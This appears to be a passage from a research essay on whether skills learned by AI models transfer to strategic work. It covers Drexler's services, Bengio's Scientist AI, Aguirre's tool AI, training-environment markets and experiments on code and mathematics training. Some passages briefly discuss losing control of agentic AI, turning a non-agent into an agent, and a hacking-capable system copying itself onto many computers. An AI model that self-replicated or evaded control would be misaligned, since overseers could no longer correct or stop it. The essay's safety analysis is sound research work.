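These findings weaken Sutskever's contrast as an argument about transfer. If 10,000 hours of contest programming does little for a model's skill in law or management, the model may be transferring what it learned no worse than people do. The student who practiced less isn't evidence that people transfer skills better, because that student's advantage existed before the practice began. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests. Because there is little evidence that chess makes people cleverer, they attribute the gap to able people taking up chess and doing well at it. Sutskever's successful student may likewise have been a quick learner who happened to try programming.

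The contrast could still hold for learning speed. People may transfer little from one field to another and still pick up a new field with far less practice than a model needs. The experiments on chess, music and programming lessons hardly address this, since they mainly test what pupils can do after the training, not how quickly they then learn something else. Thorndike and Woodworth recognized this limitation in their own work, allowing that practice might fail to improve a second ability and still help a person improve it faster. Greenblatt hopes to train a very similar skill into models, and the human evidence doesn't rule it out.

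The human experiments also involve far less practice than AI training. We can learn little from a 25-hour course about whether practising hundreds of thousands of problems broadens skill or entrenches narrow habits. Elite careers involve much more practice, and *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews them in fields including science, music, sport and chess. According to *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, an account from Güllich's university, RPTU, world-class performers had practised more disciplines when young than people just below that level, and had improved more gradually. This fits Sutskever's preference for the less drilled student. It also fits the argument for training models on a wide range of tasks, though it can't show that the variety caused the success.

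### What sceptics should expect to see

If gains stay close to the training tasks, RL on mathematics should help a lot with new mathematics problems, less with physics and very little with negotiation, once researchers have removed format gain. Models should do better on well-known tests than on new tests of the same ability, because developers have built training tasks with the well-known ones in mind. Adding environments should improve the skills they cover without reducing the training needed for the next skill. Companies would then have to buy new environments whenever they entered a new line of work.

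Sceptics can attribute the improvement in essays and other hard-to-check work to better pretraining or direct practice. They would find it much harder to explain a model's large improvement at a kind of work that its developers had deliberately kept out of both pretraining and later training. Patel told Greenblatt that the disagreement over how far skill in verifiable work would carry over to persuading a president or running Google was empirical.

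## The view that strategic skill depends on what companies train

Greenblatt and Patel disagree about how far skill in one kind of work carries over to another. Other writers put more weight on what developers set out to build. One group thinks developers can leave out strategic skill, because people can get most of what they want from AI without it. The opposite argument is that companies will train it on purpose, because managing, selling, trading and negotiating are paid work.

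### AlphaFold, a capable system without strategy

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts this shape from the sequence of amino acids. It learned from structures already determined by experiment, so its developers could score each prediction against a known answer. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaFold 2 has predicted more than 200 million structures, which would have taken hundreds of millions of years to determine by experiment. More than 3 million researchers have used the database of these predictions, and the work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

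AlphaFold's task involves no rival, budget or long series of decisions. Its training would not have rewarded understanding what rival drug companies want or how a regulator might react. Carlsmith lists classifying proteins among the tasks that don't seem to need planning or a broad picture of the world, at least at current levels of performance.

AlphaFold shows that an AI system can have great scientific value without strategic skill. It is weaker evidence about what companies will build for profit, since its database is free. A narrow project can also end. DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team after eight years, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, which describes the program's original task as largely accomplished. To turn a predicted protein shape into a medicine, people still have to choose a disease, raise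 money, run trials and persuade a regulator, so the strategic work stays with them.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed organising all of advanced AI in roughly this way. He argued that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every skill. General ability can come from a large collection of services, as long as one of them develops new services. A customer with a new need would get a new tool, and nobody would have to build a single system that can learn and do everything.

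Drexler's main example is engineering design. One component talks with the client and turns speech and sketches into an informal description. Another turns the description into technical specifications. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the specifications and tries again. Other systems compare and screen the results before anything is built. Developers train and select each component for its own part of the job, and Drexler expects this to remove abilities that don't help with that part. Developers can also limit the information a component receives, the size of the model and what it remembers between tasks.

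Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions. Machines have an advantage where speed matters, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, so competition will push people to hand over those choices. Long-term strategy leaves more time to decide. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader in a hurry can quickly pick one.

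This argument is more about who holds authority than about what the machines can do. An adviser that produces excellent strategic options has strategic skill even if it never acts on them. Drexler includes strategic planning among the tasks that a general learning system might have to master. The proposal therefore keeps most components narrow but allows the collection to have strategic skill.

### Scientist AI and tool AI

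Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed a system that would understand the world without acting in it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They describe three "pillars" of agency: actions available to the agent, goals that make it prefer some outcomes to others, and the intelligence to reason from what it knows. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them, so removing any one prevents most ways of losing control.

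The proposed "Scientist AI" has no goals of its own and can act only in very limited ways. Its world model generates theories of cause and effect to explain observations, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. A second part uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. If asked whether a drug will shrink a tumour, the system would return a probability and an explanation. Because it would keep no aims from one question to the next, it would not plan how to get the drug made.

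Scientist AI would still be broadly intelligent, and could presumably estimate how a rival would respond to an offer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, then having other software carry out the answers and report the results. To prevent this, they suggest having another copy of the system block answers whose estimated risk of harm is too high. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

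They also discuss narrowing intelligence itself, by training a system on limited data for one task or by distilling a small specialist from a general model. AlphaFold and self-driving cars are closer to this approach. Cross-domain transfer threatens it more directly than the others.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) warns against systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and recommends building "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives three examples of the least worrying kind, which have only one of the properties: a program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is very capable. Systems with two of the properties would need much more careful management.

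Tool AI can include narrow strategic skill, such as that of a bidding program, which competes against others for something of value. Aguirre wants to prevent a general system that could use such skill anywhere. To enforce the limit, Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, backed by security features in the chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which makes them liable for harm even without negligence, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from it. Aguirre accepts that these limits would delay cures for some diseases.

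### Pressures against leaving strategy out

These proposals show how developers could build useful systems with little strategic skill, or keep that skill separate from the power to act, but companies may not choose to do either. The strongest reason to doubt that they will is that strategic ability is useful in itself. Carlsmith gives this more weight than the other pressures, and points out that selling a product, running an experiment and winning a political contest all involve predicting the results of different actions and choosing among them in a changing world. Customers also tend to prefer results to advice. Carlsmith quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen's remark that people want to be at their destination more than they want good directions from Google Maps.

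Generality also has practical advantages. A single personal assistant is easier to work with than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel, and a factory with flexible robots doesn't have to replace them whenever it changes its product. Specialists can produce better results, as a good camera takes better pictures than a phone, but most people still use their phones.

Specialized AI systems may still act strategically when they work together. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue the company's long-term profit, though none does so alone. People could perform some of the steps as a check, but competition would put pressure on companies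 to remove anyone who slowed the system down.

Current training methods make specialisation harder still. AlphaFold learned from biological data, whereas a language-model assistant is first pretrained on nearly every kind of text. Carlsmith notes that training on large collections of web text is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its situation. Developers can still use such a model to provide one of Drexler's services, but they would have to suppress or remove its broad knowledge to make the service specialised.

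Carlsmith also warns against predicting that machines will need the same abilities people use for a task. Such predictions have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with much less than the broad understanding of what is going on that driving might seem to demand. Carlsmith would take substantial comfort if systems without planning and strategic awareness turned out to be just as useful.

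### Buying strategic skill directly

Companies can also pay to train models in strategic skill, as they already do for office skills. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies selling training environments in January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers.

Some of these companies hire developers to copy websites such as DoorDash, the food-delivery service, so that a model can practise ordering without touching the real site. A copy often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent. Other copies imitate the messaging service Slack, the sales software Salesforce, or Gmail. Sellers can combine these into a longer task in which the model receives a message halfway through with a request to change what it is building.

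Companies buy training material for professional work from a different kind of seller. Firms such as Mercor and Surge find accountants, lawyers, doctors and bankers to write tasks, model answers and marking schemes. Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge's annualised revenue was close to $1 billion. This and several of their other figures are estimates, but companies are clearly directing money towards this kind of training. Kourabi and Patel attribute advertised improvements in making spreadsheets and slides directly to additional RL.

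Tests have moved in the same direction. OpenAI built GDPval, a set of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or making slides for a resort's adviser. Experts compared each model's work with a professional's, without a fixed answer key. According to Kourabi and Patel, the best model in January 2026 matched or beat the professional on about 71% of tasks.

These products cover business work much better than business strategy. Filing a tax return takes knowledge and care, but nobody adapts to what the model does. A message that changes the instructions adds a second person with their own wishes, but that person is still cooperative. Code remained the most sought-after subject. The trade in these products therefore shows that companies will pay to add a valuable skill directly, but it is only indirect evidence that they will do the same for negotiation or management.

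### What could hold companies back

Strategic work is harder to turn into training tasks than code. SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, began with about 450,000 proposed software changes on GitHub. A program kept those that met several conditions, including having tests that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 21,336 usable tasks. No comparable archive holds hundreds of thousands of business deals, each with a test that shows whether the negotiator could have done better. This gives some support to the podcaster Patel's doubts about building environments for such work.

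Strategic skill is harder to train for some kinds of work than others. A trader's profit gives a daily score, and a seller makes many attempts and soon learns which ones succeed. A manager, like a founder, may wait years for a single result. If companies train for strategic skill because it is profitable, skill at trading and selling will likely come well before skill at management, which is closer to the broad competence that worries people.

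Customers may also be slow to trust AI with important decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* observes that systems for predicting criminal risk, insurance risk or child maltreatment mostly use decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are harder to test for safety. Other businesses can refuse to deal with an AI agent. Kourabi and Patel report that Amazon blocked ChatGPT Agent from its shopping site, which protected its advertising and gave it bargaining power.

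These obstacles could delay the use of strategic AI and reduce what a company earns from it, but companies would still have a reason to train it. Even a cautious executive who insists on making every final decision would pay more for an adviser with good strategic judgment. There could therefore be a strong market for strategic skill even if leaders keep their authority, as Drexler expects.

### Inevitable because skills transfer, or because it pays

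People who call strategic AI inevitable may mean that skills transfer, so training on mathematics and code will produce strategic competence whether or not the developer intends it. They may instead mean that strategic competence is so valuable that some company will train for it.

Suppose a developer trained a model heavily on mathematics and code but left management, selling and negotiation out of the later stages of training. If transfer is strong, the model would still become a better strategist. If strategic skill improves only because commercial demand leads companies to train for it, the model would improve little. Its existing strategic ability would come from pretraining, and a competitor's model that was trained for strategy would overtake it.

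The remedy also depends on the cause. If commercial demand is the cause, a developer can decline to build the skill, and governments can make it less profitable through liability or restrictions on use. One company's restraint would achieve little if its rivals carried on, so "inevitable" here means that competition would probably produce the skill even though each company could decline to build it. If transfer is the cause, declining to train on strategy wouldn't be enough. Developers would have to limit general training itself, which is closer to what Aguirre's caps on computing power would do.

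Transfer and targeted training could both contribute to strategic skill. If training on code gives a model some of the skills negotiation requires, a company would need less negotiation training to develop the rest. Partial transfer would then make strategic skill cheaper to develop, but companies would still have to train for it.

### Whether broad strategic skill is the right threshold

Greenblatt argues that AI could transform the world through chips, robots and factories even if it were poor at politics, so this debate may set the threshold for transformative AI too high. The robots could build more factories, the factories could make more chips, and the chips could run more AI. In the conversation with Patel, Greenblatt called the result an industrial explosion.

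Patel suggested that a visitor to the 18th century who started building steamships, telegraphs and machine guns might change the world more than one who sought influence by mastering the politics of Westminster, even if the builder barely understood parliament. Greenblatt agreed, and added that people might not understand much of the research or the economy that such AI systems were building.

Carlsmith sets a similar threshold, under which a system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that brings significant power. Those tasks can be scientific research or hacking as well as political strategy. Specialised systems that can plan and understand their situation could still be very dangerous. One skilled in biology might design a new virus, and one skilled at hacking might copy itself onto many computers. Excluding business and politics from a model's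 training would not, by itself, make the model safe.

Technical skill may not be enough without some ability to deal with people. The visitor with plans for a steamship would need iron, coal, workers and someone to pay for them. An AI system building chip factories would need land, electricity, permits and suppliers, unless people had already given it control of these or arranged them for it. Greenblatt's scenario therefore needs either some strategic skill in the AI or a great deal of human cooperation. Competing companies and governments might cooperate willingly, as they already do when they build data centres.

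## Whether code in pretraining improves reasoning that has nothing to do with code

Commercial interest in code already shapes pretraining. Code made up 4.5% of the pretraining mixture for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3 (Aryabumi, Su et al., *To Code, or Not to Code?*, 2025). If that code also improves a model's reasoning about law, people or everyday events, transfer between domains begins before RL. Researchers can test this fairly cleanly by pretraining small models from scratch on mixtures that differ only in how much code they contain.

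### The GPT-3.5 conjecture

A month after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published a post that tried to trace its abilities to their sources. One ability was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. By their account, the original GPT-3 of 2020, which was not trained on code, could not reason this way. A later version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions did it poorly, and the first GPT-3.5 models, trained on both code and instructions, did it well. Fu and colleagues concluded that code was "the number one suspect" as the source of this ability.

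Fu and colleagues had some supporting evidence. Google's PaLM had a small share of code in its training data and could reason step by step, and an early OpenAI code model with 12 billion parameters did well on tests of reasoning in ordinary language. The idea was also intuitive, since a program solves a problem one step at a time. But they stressed that these were correlations, with no hard evidence that code was the cause. Interconnects' *Code*, a newsletter article that quoted their list, called the evidence circumstantial.

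Nobody outside OpenAI could test the conjecture on the models that had prompted it. OpenAI had not disclosed which base model GPT-3.5 came from. Fu and colleagues thought it was probably not the original GPT-3, because GPT-3.5's training data ran to 2021 instead of 2019 and it could read 8,192 tokens at once instead of 2,048. Code was therefore one of several differences between the two generations, along with newer data, instruction tuning and possibly a larger model. Fu and colleagues suggested comparing three models of 11 or 12 billion parameters that had learned from similar text, but did not run the comparison.

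### Early experiments with small models

The first controlled studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that were very small even for the time. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, pretrained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on about 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python code. They compared it with two existing text-only models, one of the same size and one with 13 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

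| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese law exam | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Judging whether code answers a question | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

Ma and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that code significantly improves general reasoning. On tests unrelated to code, the model pretrained with code scored 0.2 points higher in science and 1.7 points higher in law than the text-only model of the same size. The three models' logic scores match 8, 10 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so they may differ by only one or two questions. After instruction fine-tuning, the model trained with code at both stages scored lower than the text-only model of the same size in science (41.9% against 44.5%) and analogies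 (27.2% against 30.5%).

The comparison also did not control for the amount of training data. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, pointed out that the text-only models had learned from about 26.5 billion tokens and the model with code from about 42 billion. Any advantage might have come from the extra training rather than from code in particular.

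Petty and colleagues varied the amount of code in two ways. In one set of models, they held the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced between 0% and 90% of the text with code. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. For each of these larger mixtures, they also trained a text-only model on the same total number of tokens as a control. Every model had about 374 million parameters, and they trained each version from five random starting points to average out chance differences.

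Code helped in both sets when the answer had a formal structure. In one test, models had to turn sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas, with known words and phrases in positions they had not seen before. On the harder sentences of a simplified version, a line fitted to the fixed-total models' results rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code. Multi-digit arithmetic also improved, though in the fixed-total models it peaked when code made up 40 to 50% of the mixture.

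Other abilities declined as the share of code rose: turning active sentences into passive ones, general knowledge (such as how many legs a horse has) and working out what a speaker implies. For example, when one person asks "But aren't you afraid?" and another replies that sharks never attack anybody, the model must decide whether the reply means yes or no. These losses also appeared when Petty and colleagues added code without removing any text, so a shortage of text can't fully explain them. Understanding implied meaning is one of the few abilities in this research that bears directly on strategic competence, because negotiators and managers often have to work out what other people mean.

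Across the broad collection of tasks, code significantly raised the upper quartile of the effects and increased their spread, but did not significantly change the average.

### How much code, and what kind

Aryabumi and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, ran a larger study over the same period. They pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters and varied the share of code, its quality and when the model saw it. Their reasoning score was the average of 11 tests of skills such as answering questions, completing sentences and judging whether one statement follows from another.

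The percentages are relative, so an 8% gain would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 54%. Among models trained on a constant mixture of code and text, reasoning was best with 25% code, 3.4% above a text-only model. The benefit lasted until code made up about 75% of the mixture, and a model trained only on code did 18.3% worse than the text-only one. World knowledge fell steadily as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

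The order of training mattered more than the share of code. Models trained first on code and then mostly on text reasoned 8.8% better than the text-only model, although they had seen less than half as much text. Models that started on an even mixture of code and text and then switched to text gained 8.2% in reasoning and 4.1% in knowledge. This is the best evidence that code in pretraining can improve language skills outside programming, but the gains are modest, and the tests are short questions that involve no planning or opponent.

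The quality of the training data also affected reasoning. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the data for models trained only on code with Python problems whose solutions they had formally verified, reasoning improved by 9% and programming by 44.9%. Replacing some of the programs with web markup improved reasoning by 2.8%, and replacing some with discussions and notebooks in which people explain code improved it by 6.3%, but both changes slightly worsened programming. These additions contain much more ordinary language than programs do, so some of the benefit researchers attribute to code may come from the prose around it.

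### Damaging code to see which part helps

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, studied the separate properties of code more systematically. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not pretraining, so their results show how code affects a model that is already pretrained. They prepared 120,000 programming instructions with answers and an equal number in ordinary language, and fine-tuned models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 3,331 experiments.

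They first compared an untuned model with versions tuned on code, on text and on an even mixture. Either the code version or the mixed version came first on 64% of the natural-language tasks. This is weak evidence that code helped, because two of the four models had been tuned on at least some code, so one of them would come first half the time by chance, and two thirds of the time if the untuned model never won. The figure was 86% for mathematics and code comprehension, which is much stronger evidence, so the benefit was clearest on tasks close to code.

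Waheed and colleagues then damaged either the code's structure, for example by removing all spaces and line breaks, or its meaning, for example by replacing variable names with placeholders or comments with irrelevant ones. Structural damage reduced performance more, especially in mathematics and code. Code with absurd or misleading comments remained surprisingly useful.

The most informative results came from rewriting the programs in other forms. Pseudocode (steps written without the exact grammar of any programming language) and flowcharts often matched real code on tasks other than writing programs. A numbered list of the same steps in plain English generally did worst. Models seem to benefit from a notation that makes order and branching visible, even if a computer can't run it.

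### Whether code is simply cleaner data

The main objection to these gains is that code may just be tidier than web text. Programmers run their code, check it for errors and follow strict formatting rules, while web pages often contain advertisements and broken sentences. Replacing some web text with code would raise the average quality of the training data, and well-edited prose might do the same. The results with verified Python problems show that quality matters a great deal. But tidiness alone can't explain why code helped Petty and colleagues' models with logical formulas and hurt them on implied meaning, or why misleading comments did so little damage in the fine-tuning experiments.

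Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) test the objection more directly in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and applied quality filters to both text and code. They put runnable programs, stripped of comments and explanations, in one category, and material that mixes code with explanation, such as worked problems in finance or science, in another. They then pretrained models with and without the pure programs, but kept the mixed material in both. When they removed the programs, they expanded the other categories to keep the total number of tokens the same.

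Their main model did worse with pure code than without it on several non-programming tests. It scored 2.1% and 2.4% lower on two tests of common sense, and 14.4% lower on average in mathematics. They repeated the comparison on four other models, two of them mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks. The pairs below give the percentage of correct answers with pure code, then without it.

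| Model | Contest mathematics (MATH) | Olympiad problems | Harder school science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 sub-networks | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 41.0 / 48.8 |
| 16 sub-networks | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 43.7 / 46.1 |
| 5 billion parameters | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 58.3 / 61.0 |
| 1 billion parameters | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 28.5 / 36.3 |

All four models did better at contest mathematics and science without pure code, but better on olympiad problems with it. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that code lowered their main model's olympiad score by 47%. The olympiad scores are low and therefore unstable, which makes them poor evidence that code either helps or hurts.

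The gains in mathematics also have a simple explanation. Removing the programs made room for more of everything else, including mathematics, and models trained on more mathematics get better at it. The science and common-sense results are harder to explain this way. They suggest that when the competing text is clean, bare code has no special benefit for general reasoning and may displace more useful material. Without code, however, the 5-billion-parameter model's score on one standard programming test fell sharply, from 48.8% to 25.0%.

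Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains in earlier studies partly to mixed material that other researchers had counted as code. To test whether structured reasoning caused the gains, they trained a simple classifier to recognise text laid out like code, and used it to pick out passages of mathematics with explicit steps and subgoals. They replaced some of their ordinary mathematics with these passages, without increasing the total. Average scores in mathematics rose by 17.6%, though scores on easier school problems fell slightly, and programming scores fell by about 1%. The chosen passages were also longer, averaging 2,821 units of text against 531 in a standard collection of contest problems, so length or detail may account for part of the gain.

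### Three proposed mechanisms

One explanation researchers offer for a special effect of code is that it teaches a model to track changing state. If a program sets a balance to 100, subtracts 30 and prints the result, a model must keep track of the balance to predict the output. The same skill would help with a story where people pass objects around, or a deal whose terms keep changing. Petty and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues which found that models trained on code are better at tracking entities. Like the GPT-3.5 evidence, that study compared existing models, which may have differed in other ways. Another comparison of existing models found no benefit from code on tasks drawn from cognitive psychology.

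A second explanation is that code trains models to track long-range dependencies. Fu and colleagues quote Peter Liu, a researcher at Google, who observed that the next word in ordinary language usually depends on nearby words, whereas code has to close brackets opened much earlier and use functions defined far away. Interconnects adds that a story can still work if only its last few sentences are exactly right, but a program fails if a definition at the top of the file is wrong. Learning to track these dependencies could plausibly help a model hold a long argument together, but none of the experiments above isolates this effect, and this explanation has the least support of the three.

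The best-supported explanation is that code spells out procedures. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) reports that models could learn what a program does from its source code, without seeing example inputs and outputs, and then work out results for new inputs. They learned better from code than from equivalent descriptions in ordinary language. This agrees with the poor results for plain-English steps in the fine-tuning experiments and with the success of step-by-step mathematics in pretraining. Petty and colleagues checked whether their models had merely learned to write tidier formulas. Training on code did little to improve how well the models balanced parentheses, so the gain came from a better grasp of how the parts of a sentence fit together.

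If this explanation is right, training on code should help a model break a task into steps and follow them in order, which is part of planning. The explanation gives little reason to expect that such training would help the model understand rivals or partners, whose intentions don't follow a written procedure.

### An experiment that could settle it

The question of which properties of code improve reasoning is still open, as Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Code Is Equal*. A decisive study would train copies of one model from scratch on five mixtures that had all passed the same quality filter:

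1. text alone
2. text with pure programs
3. text with explained code
4. text with other highly structured writing, such as proofs and technical procedures
5. text with programs whose lines are in random order

The scrambled programs would keep the vocabulary of code but lose its procedures, long-range links and changing state. If they helped as much as intact programs, none of those three mechanisms could be the main cause. If proofs and procedures helped as much as explained code, the benefit would come from structured reasoning in general. If intact programs helped more than all the other mixtures, that would be strong evidence for the original conjecture.

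A trial of whether code in pretraining improves unrelated reasoning would have to test the models after fine-tuning as well as before. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The mixtures that scored best before SFT often did not score best afterwards. For models with 1 billion parameters, the correlation between scores before and after averaged 0.59, and on one common-sense test it was negative for the smaller models. The trial would therefore have to put every model through identical SFT and reinforcement learning, and score the answers in a way that ignores their format. It would also have to include tasks far from code, such as interpreting an ambiguous offer or revising a plan when a partner withdraws.

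The experiment would also need models of several sizes. Aryabumi and colleagues could not afford to train very large ones, but told VentureBeat they expected their findings to hold at greater scale. Training on five mixtures, each with a fixed total amount of data and again with the extra material added on top, from five random starting points, would take 50 runs. At the compute they report for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, that comes to at least 690,000 chip-hours, which a large AI company could afford and most universities could not. If the advantage of intact programs over equally clean, structured text grew with model size and extended to the ambiguous offers, models would be learning something close to strategic skill from code. If the advantage stayed within mathematics and logic, a company would have little reason to expect heavy training on code to make a model better at negotiating.

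## Whether reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improves other abilities

Most of the dispute about transfer concerns supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. Researchers can study these fairly cheaply by training one open model only on mathematics problems. Most later experiments of this kind are responses to *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, a 2025 paper by Huan and colleagues that was revised for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

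### An audit of open models

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 open models that various developers had tuned for reasoning. They sorted the tests into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. For most models that had become good at mathematics, the gain had not transferred to the other two groups.

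To compare models, the team defined a transferability index. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the score before training, so a rise from 20% to 30% is a relative gain of 0.5. The index for a group of tests is

index = 100 × (mean relative gain on that group) / (mean relative gain on the mathematics tests).

An index of 100 means that the model improved proportionally as much on the group as it did in mathematics. A negative index means that it got worse on the group.

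The 2025 version lists the index for nine models trained by SFT and six trained by RL. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index, from −3.1 down to −166.3, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. But developers had built seven of the nine SFT models from versions already tuned to follow instructions, and all six RL models from base models. A model that already follows instructions well has more room to get worse at it. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 80.0% on a test of following instructions, against 47.4% for its base model.

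### One base model trained two ways

Huan and colleagues removed that difference by starting every copy from Qwen3-14B-Base and training on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL copy trained for 140 steps. For the SFT copies, a larger model from the same family wrote worked solutions, and they discarded the wrong ones. They report two SFT copies, labelled "think" and "no-think". The scores are percentages.

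| Test | Base model | SFT, think | SFT, no-think | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
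| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL copy beat the base model on all 12 tests, though by only 2.6 points in medicine and 0.8 in following instructions. The "think" copy nearly matched it in contest mathematics and science but did worse in programming, medicine and every test that needs little reasoning.

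The team also measured how much training had changed the model's choice of words. For each token a trained copy wrote, they checked how far down the base model's list of likely tokens it ranked. The average drop was 0.98 places for the RL copy and 10.6 for the "no-think" copy. In one test, a user asked the model to repeat the request and then write a resignation email. The RL copy repeated the request and wrote a usable email. An SFT copy kept going over the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens without writing the email.

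In the 2026 version, Huan and colleagues attribute the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it wrote itself, and no longer to RL as such. RL trains a model this way, whereas imitating a stronger model's solutions is off-policy. On-policy training transferred better even when it used supervised learning. This fits the word-choice measurements, since a model's own successful attempts already consist of tokens it was likely to choose.

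### Working out the index by hand

The table contains everything needed to calculate the RL copy's index on the four other reasoning tests:

- mathematics: (3.28 + 3.09 + 0.45 + 0.21) / 4 = 1.76
- science, programming, planning, medicine: (0.35 + 0.37 + 5.11 + 0.07) / 4 = 1.48
- index: 100 × 1.48 / 1.76 = 84

The paper reports an index of 79.6, which suggests that most of the mathematical gain carried over, but without one test, ACPBench, the index is about 15. The ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. That gain is more than five times the starting score because the starting score was so low.

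ACPBench scores also don't separate RL from imitation, since both SFT copies scored slightly higher than the RL copy. Calculated the same way, the "think" copy's index is about 86, which is better than the RL copy's, but it falls to about zero without ACPBench. The "no-think" copy's index is more than 700 because its gain in mathematics, which the index divides by, was so small. Because the index can depend so heavily on one benchmark and be inflated by a small gain in mathematics, it can't rank training methods.

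The starting score of 10.7% is suspiciously low, because Huan and colleagues used ACPBench's multiple-choice questions. Guessing would score 25% on questions with four options, and 10.7% would match guessing only if each question had more than nine. Another base model in the audit, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.3%. Poor planning can't explain a score that far below chance. More likely, the scoring program could not find an answer in most of what the base models wrote, and any training that taught them to finish with a clear answer would have raised the score. If so, most of the ACPBench improvement would have come from answer formatting, as with the boxed answers that Lyu rescored.

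The same problem probably exaggerates the damage from SFT. HaluEval asks for a yes or a no, so random guessing would score about 50%, yet the SFT copies scored 2.3% and 3.3%. They can't have become that bad at recognising false statements, so they had probably stopped giving the short answers that the program looks for. A user would still find such a model less helpful, but it may not have lost the underlying ability.

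### The same problems in another laboratory

In October 2026 Cheng, Huang, Zhu and Sojoudi, of the University of California, Berkeley, closely repeated Huan and colleagues' experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used the same Qwen base model, the same kind of RL and problems from the same mathematics collection, but trained for 200 steps instead of 140. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on the same problems.

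| Test | Qwen, before and after RL | Gemma, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 / 33.1 | 25.9 / 28.4 |
| GPQA | 42.4 / 47.3 | 38.1 / 35.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 / 23.6 | 24.4 / 21.0 |
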